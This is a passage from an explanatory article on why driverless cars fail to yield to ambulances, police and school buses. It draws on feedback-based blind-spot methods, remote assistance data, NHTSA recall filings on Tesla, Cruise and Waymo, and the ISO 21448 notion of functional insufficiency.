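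All the versions that learn blind spots from feedback assume that the car's errors correlate with something it can observe. Unmarked police cars are a hard case because they look like ordinary saloons. Correcting the car's mistake on one would either teach the random forest nothing that generalises or make it flag every saloon as a possible blind spot.

The methods also depend on an overseer noticing the problem in time. If overseers miss half the ambulances, finding a blind spot takes twice as many visits. Reaction time is another difficulty, as the 2020 paper acknowledges. If the software updates its description ten times a second and the overseer takes 1.5 seconds to react, the correction arrives 15 descriptions late, and the software has to work out which description the correction applies to.

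Drivers may also respond more readily to some dangers than to others. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) analysed 1,887 episodes in which cars with driver assistance closed in on something, 308 of which ended with the system disengaging. The odds of disengagement in the next quarter-second were about 20% higher for each 0.01 per second by which the visual signs of a closing gap exceeded a reference based on human braking. An ambulance coming up from behind produces no such signs through the windscreen, so a supervising driver would have to rely on the mirrors and the siren.

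Overseers also step in when they don't need to. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), Tesla users described taking over because they felt uncomfortable or didn't trust the car. One driver pressed the accelerator during a left turn across traffic instead of waiting to see whether the car would speed up enough.

Needless corrections break the rule that a safe situation never receives an "unacceptable" label. If overseers intervene needlessly in 1 visit in 100, about 63% of safe situations will have at least one false correction after 100 visits each, and the algorithm will mark them all as blind spots. Engineers could let the algorithm estimate the false correction rate, as it does for demonstrations, but then a single genuine correction would be weaker evidence of a blind spot.

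The quality of the labels may also change as the car improves. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that disengagement records are affected by false alarms and misses by human supervisors, whose ability to supervise varies in complex ways as the automation develops. Boredom may be one reason, since a supervisor who has had nothing to do for weeks may be slow to react to the first ambulance.

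### Related tests with real cars

No published study appears to have tested the blind-spot method on a real car, but related methods have been tested on real cars. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) let a human expert take over from a learning program in both simulated and real driving. The program improved its policy by learning from the expert's driving, and performed better than it did with two earlier training methods. It also learned what level of uncertainty indicated risk.

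Human feedback is useful when a car can sense an ambulance but hasn't learned to yield to it, though it would not help if the car's sensors recorded no difference between an ambulance and a van.

Other methods let the machine decide when to ask for help. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes ThriftyDAgger, which requests help when several trained networks disagree or when the robot seems unlikely to finish its task. An ambulance might not set off either trigger, because the networks may all classify it as a van and the car can complete its trip while holding the ambulance up.

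Ramakrishnan and colleagues predicted errors instead of retraining the policy partly because they expected prediction to need less data. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018) offers some support for this, as it found that predicting a driving model's failures was easier than predicting the correct driving decision. The study trained software to predict when the model's speed or steering would differ from a human driver's, so that the car could alert a person to take over.

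The largest of these tests used BMW development vehicles. Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion of State and Camera Information*, trained a network on recordings that ended either in normal driving or in a disengagement triggered by a person or the car's own safety system. TUM (2021), the Munich university behind the work, announced that the software could recognise potentially critical situations seven seconds ahead, which would be enough time to involve a person in many cases.

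But TUM also says that the software can only predict kinds of situation that have occurred before. A related study, *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, used more than 2,600 disengagements from over six months of BMW test drives. If 1 in 1,000 of those involved an active emergency vehicle, the network would have had two or three examples to learn from.

After a warning, the driver still has to take control safely. *DeepTake* (2020), which predicts how drivers will respond to a request to take over, cites earlier findings that an alarm does not guarantee this. In the video games, by contrast, the overseer answered every question immediately and correctly.

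### Remote assistance in 2026

Driverless taxis have no driver to alert, so their companies rely on remote assistance, in which people away from the car advise it when it sends a request for help. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent seven companies questions about this, and his office published the findings in March as *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The assistants generally answer questions or approve a plan, while the car's software does the steering and braking. Tesla is an exception, because its staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

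The companies gave these figures for network delay in one direction:

| Company | Average delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, assistants in the US | 150 ms | Not reported |
| Waymo, assistants overseas | 250 ms | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not reported |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 ms |
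| Aurora and Tesla | Not provided | Not provided |

The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. When an ambulance is approaching, network delay is probably a smaller problem than the time a remote assistant takes to respond. If the ambulance is gaining on the car at 10 metres per second, it gets 5 metres closer during a network delay of 250 milliseconds each way. It gets another 100 metres closer if the assistant needs ten seconds to take in the scene and answer. The published figures don't include this human response time.

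Staffing limits how often the cars can get human help. *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (Axios, 2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars. If each car needed a person 14% of the time, as the FlappyBird agent did after corrections, 3,000 cars would need 420 assistants at a time. With 70, each car can have help for at most 2.3% of the time on average, or about 1 minute 24 seconds an hour. None of the seven companies would disclose how often its cars request help, so outsiders can't tell how close they are to such a limit.

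Markey is a critic of the industry and is preparing legislation, and his report reflects both. But in his letter to the road safety regulator, Markey (2026) accepted that remote assistants "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup.

Remote assistants make mistakes too. The companies told Markey that their cars would reject dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The 2019 method was designed for this kind of problem, since it estimates where both the car and the human are likely to be wrong. To use it, companies would need records of their assistants' errors.

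Remote assistance also differs from the blind-spot method in what triggers a request for help. According to Markey's office, assistants step in when a car can't proceed or is unsure how to. A car that has mistaken an ambulance for a van meets neither condition, so it doesn't send a request. A blind-spot model could trigger one anyway, if earlier feedback had marked the situation as risky.

A remote assistant's answer depends on the car's equipment, because the assistant receives only what the car transmits. If the car has no microphone and an ambulance is outside its cameras' view, the assistant is no more likely than the software to recognise it. An overseer in the driver's seat can still hear the siren.

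## Failures on public roads and what caused them

When a driverless car blocks an ambulance, it may have failed at any of the five steps of giving way: detecting the ambulance, recognising that it is on an emergency call, locating it, working out how to respond, and carrying out that response.

The most detailed public explanations come from recall reports. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its cars must report it to NHTSA, the road safety regulator, even if a remote software update can fix it. The company writes the report itself, and outsiders usually can't check it against the car's recordings.

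Most of the documented cases from 2026 involve Waymo, but this doesn't show that its cars are worse at yielding than others. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) calls the company the virtually undisputed leader in robotaxis, and a larger fleet will have more incidents at the same failure rate.

### Tesla's crashes into parked emergency vehicles

The best-known early cases involved cars with a driver. In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, had hit stationary emergency vehicles. By June 2022, the regulator's file, numbered EA22-002, covered 16 crashes into first-responder and road-maintenance vehicles.

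In most of these crashes, the car's forward collision warning came on just before impact, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact. Where NHTSA had video, it estimated that a driver could have seen the scene about eight seconds before the crash.

A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 64 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. It covers 240 metres in eight seconds but only 30 metres in one, so a warning in the last second comes too late to prevent the crash, even though the car has detected something.

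These crashes suggest that the cars either failed at the first step, detection, or responded to it late, because a car can avoid hitting a fire engine without recognising it as one. The file doesn't establish why the cars reacted so late. Possible causes include flare from flashing lamps, which the PaniCar study examined, and radar software that ignores stationary objects.

NHTSA focused on driver attention and, when it closed the investigation in April 2024, concluded that Autopilot had not done enough to maintain it. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings, and NHTSA opened a new query into whether that remedy worked.

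### Cruise's collision with a fire engine

On 17 August 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise collided with a fire engine on an emergency call in San Francisco. The taxi had entered the junction on a green light. The fire engine had moved into the oncoming lane to get past traffic at a red light.

Cruise said the car identified the siren as soon as the sound was distinguishable from background noise. Buildings hid the fire engine until it was close to the junction, but the car recognised it almost immediately once it came into view. Cruise said the fire engine's path was harder to predict because it was in the oncoming lane. The car identified the risk of a collision and braked, but too late.

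On this account, the car detected and recognised the fire engine but had trouble with the third step, working out where the engine was going. The account omits how many seconds passed between the car identifying the siren and the impact. A car travelling at 11 metres per second, about 25 miles per hour, can stop in roughly two seconds and 10 metres if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Four seconds would therefore have given the car time to stay out of the junction without knowing the fire engine's path, while one second would have been too short to stop even with a perfect planner.

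The California DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet after the crash. Cruise's explanation suggests that the car braked in response to a predicted collision rather than a siren. If so, the planning software could have made the car drive more cautiously when it had detected an emergency vehicle nearby but had not determined where it was going.

### The blocked ambulance in Austin

In March 2026, a bystander in Austin, Texas, filmed what appeared to be a Waymo car blocking an ambulance responding to a deadly shooting. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* describes the car inching forward without clearing the road. A police officer appeared to speak to the company through the car's external speaker, then got in and drove it away.

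Waymo told CBS News that the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way and that a nearby officer had helped. Robert Luckritz, head of the local ambulance service, said his crews were on the scene within 57 seconds. He didn't believe the car had affected any patient's outcome, but the service had raised its concerns with Waymo.

Luckritz's reply addresses the harm to patients but does not establish how long the car delayed this ambulance. If Waymo's account of the car's behaviour is accurate, the software determined that the car needed to clear the road but failed to carry out the manoeuvre. A U-turn is risky on a narrow street because the car lies across the road halfway through.

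Other explanations also fit the video. The car may have recognised the ambulance late, or a remote assistant may have suggested the U-turn. The car's logs would show when the software first classified the ambulance as active and when it selected the U-turn, but Waymo's statement includes neither time, so the cause is unknown.

### Losing sight of a police officer

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car approached a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, an Italian account of the recall filing, describes what happened:

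1. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it stopped at the line.
2. Cross traffic hid the officer from the car.
3. The junction seemed clear, so the car moved off.
4. It collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstacle.

The car had detected the officer, recognised the signal and followed it. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on the same filing, says Waymo found that its software did not adequately retain an officer's command while the officer was temporarily hidden from view. Waymo identified no other collision linked to this fault.

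This is state aliasing over time, in which situations that call for different actions produce the same current readings. Just before the car moved off in May, the road seemed clear and no officer was in view, so its readings could have matched those from an ordinary junction where nobody is directing traffic. But an officer had already signalled the car to stop. Moving off may be acceptable at an ordinary junction, but not after that signal. If the planner's description contains only what the sensors detect now, the planner must treat both situations alike.

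The histories were different because the car's sensors had recorded the signal shortly before, so software could tell the two situations apart by keeping the command in memory.

A remembered command also has to expire, since the officer may leave or wave other drivers through while out of sight. Suppose the probability that a stop command still applies halves every 20 seconds the officer is hidden. After 5 seconds it is still 84%, but a car that treats "no officer in view" as "no command" sets it to zero at once. If moving off against the command does 100 units of harm and waiting needlessly does 1, the car should wait until the probability falls below about 1%, which takes 133 seconds. Seeing the officer again would usually show much sooner whether the command still applies.

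An obstacle hid the other vehicle from the car's sensors, but perhaps the officer had a better view of it. When the software dropped the officer's command, it may also have discarded the car's only warning of that vehicle.

Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September, according to TecnoAndroid, and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo filed the recall on 19 November, more than six months after the crash. TecnoAndroid attributes part of that delay to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how cars should handle manual signals.

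### School buses and a misplaced priority

School buses present a recognition problem similar to that of emergency vehicles. Drivers may normally pass a school bus, but must stop when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged sign on the side, is extended. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped correctly, then moved off while the signals were still active.

Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) why its cars sometimes moved off when they were waiting for a school bus. Its software includes features that keep a car from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. With this method, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was holding up the school bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved off to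 get out of the way.

In the first known case, on 22 September 2025, the car slowed to 5 miles per hour in response to the bus, then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The fault was in the fourth step, inferring what the situation required, and it began with a wrong prediction about another vehicle.

Making way for priority vehicles is useful when an ambulance is behind the car, but at a school bus it can send the car towards children crossing the road. More training examples of school buses might not have prevented this, because the car had already stopped for the bus. Waymo changed the software so that clearing the way no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals.

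Some school-bus incidents may have had other causes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes the case that led the agency to open its investigation. The car came from a side street to the right of a stopped bus, crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, then turned left and passed the stop arm on the other side. The request doesn't give a cause. The body of the bus may have hidden the stop arm from the side street, although the flashing lights and the crossing arm at the front were other clues.

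### Closed freeway lanes and a moving police roadblock

In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said that its software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" had not recognised the construction zone.

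The words "and/or" cover two different failures. In one, the perception system doesn't identify the construction zone, so the planner doesn't receive the information it needs to avoid it. In the other, the perception system identifies the zone, but the planner gives more weight to another hazard. The filing doesn't list how many of the 13 cases involved each failure, although Waymo says the Phoenix cars did not recognise the closures.

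Passenger Elliot Slade told CBS News that his Waymo sped up near construction signs, lights and distant police in May (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). It is hard to tell from inside the car whether the software missed all of these signals or detected them and still accelerated.

In June, Waymo updated its cars to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight and slow down when they might be in one. The update also improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles there. But Tiền Phong reports that eight more cars entered freeway lanes closed by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles from 1 October to 6 November. Three more did so on 9 November.

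The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked that too. The police were making a traffic break, in which patrol cars with their lights on weave across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. This clears a stretch of road ahead so that crews can remove debris or deal with a crash.

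In a traffic break, a driverless car must respond correctly to patrol cars as well as recognise them. Drivers must normally make room for an emergency vehicle coming from behind, but in a traffic break they must stay behind the patrol cars. The public accounts don't establish whether the Waymo car classed the patrol cars as slow traffic or recognised them and tried to get out of their way. In the commentary *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed back.

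On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before they can return. The company replied that the recent incidents on US 101 had caused no collisions or injuries, and that it would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. It also stopped driverless freeway trips in other states.

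### Comparing perception and planning failures

In the original ambulance example, perception fails because the car doesn't distinguish an ambulance from a white car. Several real cases had other causes. The table lists what the car had registered separately from the step that went wrong.

| Case | What the car had registered | What went wrong | Source of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla crashes, file of 2022 | An obstacle, often just before impact | Late detection or response; reason not established | NHTSA's crash data |
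| Cruise and fire engine, 2023 | Siren and fire engine | Predicting the fire engine's path in time | Cruise |
| School buses, 2025 | School bus, for which the car slowed or stopped | Inferring what was required | Waymo's recall filing |
| Construction zones, April and May 2026 | Unclear in some cases | Recognition, priorities or both | Waymo's recall filing |
| Flooded lanes, 2026 | A possible flood | Inferring or carrying out the response | Waymo's recall filing |
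| Police officer, May 2026 | The officer and the signal | Keeping the command in memory | Press accounts of Waymo's filing |
| Ambulance in Austin, March 2026 | Unknown | Unknown; the U-turn, if Waymo is right | Waymo's statement and a video |
| Traffic break, November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Press accounts |

The flood case involves no emergency vehicle, but it shows that a car can detect a hazard and still respond wrongly. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says that on faster roads its cars "may slow but not stop" after detecting a lane that may be too flooded to drive through. Better flood detection alone would not fix this.

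A partly correct response can help outsiders find the cause of a failure. If a car slows for a school bus and then continues, it has probably registered the bus. If it doesn't react at all, it may not have detected the bus, or it may have recognised it but given another goal more weight.

The boundary between perception and planning isn't always clear. Waymo's school-bus fault began in prediction, the stage after the car identifies other vehicles and before it chooses a path. The officer's signal was perceived correctly but was then missing from the information used to plan the next action.

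The distinction still matters for repairs, because neither a new sensor nor more training examples would have corrected the priority rule at the school bus. NHTSA therefore asked Waymo for video showing the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users, with further views of perception and planning where needed to explain a decision.

### Whether software fixes hold

Waymo can update its whole fleet without recalling cars to a workshop. In the school-bus case, it decided on a fix on 30 October 2025, began installing it on 5 November and finished on 17 November. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault, from 25 September to 14 November, and said no collisions had occurred.

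BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district counted at least five more violations after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. Some may have involved cars still waiting for the update, because the installation took 12 days.

That explanation was no longer enough by 9 November 2026, when NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy works, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said every affected car had the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

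Violations continued after the update, but it may still have reduced their rate. Suppose there were 10 violations in the two months before a fix and 15 in the eight school months after it. The monthly rate would have fallen from 5 to about 1.9, even though most of the violations came after the fix. If the cars also met more school buses each month because the fleet had grown, the rate per encounter would have fallen further.

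The period without citations that Waymo points to could still have included violations. According to Waymo's own filing, the company discovered the first known violation, in September 2025, through its monitoring and received no citation for it. The period also includes the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run.

The update may have corrected the known fault but left others in place. It dealt with cars that moved off because their software calculated that they were in the way. It might not help a car that approached from a side street and missed the stop arm. In its query, NHTSA will examine both the remedy and the causes of the later incidents.

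The freeway cases are clearer evidence that a fix fell short. Waymo had updated every affected car by 29 June, yet 11 cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. The last three entered them three days after Waymo added new restrictions on freeway driving. CBS News reports that the California DMV cited both the earlier corrections and restriction when it imposed its ban.

The November recall doesn't prove that the June software had exactly the same fault. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* describes the two problems as similar, and Waymo attributes the later cases to unusual circumstances. Construction crews arrange cones, signs and vehicles in many ways, so a car can handle one layout and fail at another. To show that a fix works, a company would have to test it on layouts that weren't used to design it.

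### What "functional insufficiency" means

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. It said cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. In the letter, NHTSA called the inability to detect such situations and respond appropriately a "functional insufficiency", but didn't define the term.

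ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022 on the *safety of the intended functionality*, deals with hazards that can arise even when nothing in the car has broken. Under this standard, a working camera that can't make out a flashing lamp in bright sunshine has a functional insufficiency. Another standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken camera cable.

ISO 21448 divides functional insufficiencies into two kinds:

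- An *insufficiency of specification* is a gap or mistake in what the designers specified the system should do. Rules that tell a car to clear the way for a bus, without an adequate exception for a bus that is letting children off, are an example.
- A *performance insufficiency* is a limit on what the system can technically do. A car that can't hear a siren because it has no microphone has one.

An insufficiency causes harm only under certain conditions, called triggering conditions in the standard. A missing microphone makes no difference on a quiet road, but it can matter when an ambulance approaches from behind a building. Developers are supposed to look for these conditions, change the system or restrict where it drives, and check that the remaining risk is acceptable.

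NHTSA's description fits many of the documented cases. In the school-bus filing, Waymo said the sensors for detecting and avoiding people and collisions remained fully functional while the cars passed the buses. No part had to be broken for the cars to behave wrongly, and the same is true of the ambulance example and, judging by the public accounts, of the car that lost sight of the officer.

However, the term "functional insufficiency" doesn't show what needs fixing, because it could describe a missing sensor, a lack of training examples, a short memory or a misplaced priority. NHTSA's phrase "detect and appropriately respond" combines all five steps of giving way, so engineers still have to find out which step failed.

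The label also doesn't establish that the risk is unreasonable, which is the test in ISO 21448. Whether it is unreasonable depends on how often the failure happens and how much harm it does. In its letter, NHTSA says it documented "multiple instances" but doesn't give a number or name a company. NHTSA doesn't need the ISO term to act, because US law allows it to treat poor performance as a safety defect.

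### Whether emergency scenes are edge cases

NHTSA also wrote that emergency scenes are "not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". Engineers use "edge case" for a situation at the limits of what a system was designed to handle. The term can imply that the situation is rare, or that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. Emergency scenes may be rare for one car, but they are common for a fleet and easy to foresee.

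Waymo's November recalls covered 4,488 cars. If each car met one active emergency vehicle a day, the fleet would have about 1.6 million encounters a year. Failing in 1 of every 10,000 would mean about 164 failures a year, or three a week. The encounter rate is invented to illustrate how a rare failure can become a regular problem for a city.

Developers have also long known about these situations. Traffic law sets out what drivers must do in them, and Waymo arranged its test day with police and fire services in 2017. ISO 21448 distinguishes hazardous situations that developers know about from those they have yet to discover. An ambulance with its siren on is a known situation, so its absence from a simulator is a poor excuse for failing to recognise it.

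A particular combination of details can be rare even if emergency scenes in general are not. A scene can include a police officer behind a lorry, hoses across the road or patrol cars weaving across five lanes. Hogan argues that driving is partly social, and that companies will have to solve countless such situations as they come up.

NHTSA is therefore right about the category, but not every scene within it is easy to anticipate. A developer should be able to show that its cars yield in ordinary encounters and behave cautiously in unusual ones. The traffic break was unusual, but passing on the shoulder was not a cautious response to police cars with their lights on.

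### Safety figures and missing denominators

Waymo's latest claim, reported by Rivers, is that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. BGR reports earlier claims of 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 92% fewer crashes involving pedestrians. The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road.

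These figures help in judging whether driverless cars make roads safer overall, but they don't measure how well the cars yield. A fleet could have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and still block ambulances more often, because a car can hold up an ambulance for a minute without hitting anything. Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus cases or in the 11 closed-lane cases that led to the November recall, so none of them would count as a crash.

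Human drivers also block ambulances and illegally pass school buses. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses improperly before it decided on the 2025 recall, but the filing omits the figures. Without a comparable rate for human drivers, a list of failures by driverless cars can't show which kind of driver is better at yielding.

A useful failure rate would be the number of failures divided by the number of times the cars had to yield. The school-bus filing lists 12 citations but not how many stopped buses the cars met. If they met 1,000, the citation rate was 1.2%, and if they met 100,000, it was 0.012%. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. The July letter gives neither the number of failures nor the number of encounters for emergency vehicles.

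Even with both numbers, averages could hide important differences. A company's failure rate could be low even if its cars often got stuck on narrow streets, because most of its encounters might involve an ambulance passing on the other side of a wide road, where the car needs to do very little. Companies should therefore report separately on sirens from behind, sirens at junctions, parked emergency vehicles and officers directing traffic.

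### First-responder programmes and independent tests

Waymo also says it has trained more than 15,000 first responders from over 75 agencies. This training can help a crew contact the company or move a car that is in the way, as the officer did in Austin, but the cars still need to yield without help.

TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, reviewed the programme and found that it followed industry guidance on emergency response. Its staff also took part in closed-course tests, which Waymo says confirmed that the cars could recognise officers' instructions and handle active accident scenes.

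This is independent evidence that the cars have some of the necessary abilities, but it doesn't show how reliably they use them. Waymo's announcement omits the number of test runs, the conditions and the failure rate. It mentions work on detecting sirens, but doesn't specifically list yielding to a moving ambulance among the abilities that TÜV SÜD confirmed. A test of hand signals can also end too early to catch a failure, as the crash in May 2026 shows. The car recognised the officer's instruction, so it would have passed a test that ended when it stopped at the line.

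A few successful runs can't establish a low failure rate. If a car yields correctly in all of 30 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 runs without a failure. They would also need to vary the street, the weather and the ambulance's approach, because 300 runs of one easy scene would only show that the car handles that scene.

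US regulators may eventually require driverless cars to pass a test of yielding to emergency vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the agency has begun to develop national performance standards for driverless cars and to draft new safety guidance. The announcement doesn't establish whether these will include such a test.

### How well the ambulance example fits today's robotaxis

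In ordinary conditions, a Waymo car's cameras can record flashing lamps and its microphones can pick up a siren, whereas the original car had no sensor that could distinguish an ambulance from a large white car. Waymo has also recorded emergency vehicles for training since at least 2017. None of the failures with a published explanation came from a missing type of sensor.

Waymo admits that its cars sometimes failed to recognise freeway construction zones even though they had cameras and lidar. Missing training examples fit these failures somewhat better than sensor limits do, because Waymo's June remedy included better recognition through software alone, which suggests that the sensors had already recorded useful information. Waymo's filing doesn't establish whether suitable examples were missing from the cars' training.

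The same idea applies to the car that lost sight of the officer. The software treated two situations that called for different actions as the same because its current description of the scene left out what distinguished them. The sensors had picked up the missing information a few seconds earlier, so the fault is easier to correct than one where the information is out of their reach, but it could be just as dangerous at a junction.

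In the school-bus failures, the cars stopped or slowed for the bus and then took the wrong action. Someone who assumed every failure was a recognition failure would ask for more sensors or more pictures of school buses, and might overlook the rule that made the car move.

The published explanations may underrepresent failures of recognition. When a car stops for a bus and then moves off, the company has a clear change in behaviour to investigate, but when a car keeps driving and an ambulance gets around it, there may be no complaint, citation or request for remote assistance. The cases with known causes are therefore not a random sample, and their number can't be used to estimate how often each step fails.

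Companies fit different sensors to their cars, and what those sensors can detect depends on the situation. A car with cameras but no external microphones can recognise an ambulance in plain view, but it can't detect the siren of one hidden behind a building. A Waymo car should detect that siren, although the company hasn't published how often its cars do. In Austin, public evidence doesn't show whether the car recognised the ambulance before it began to turn.
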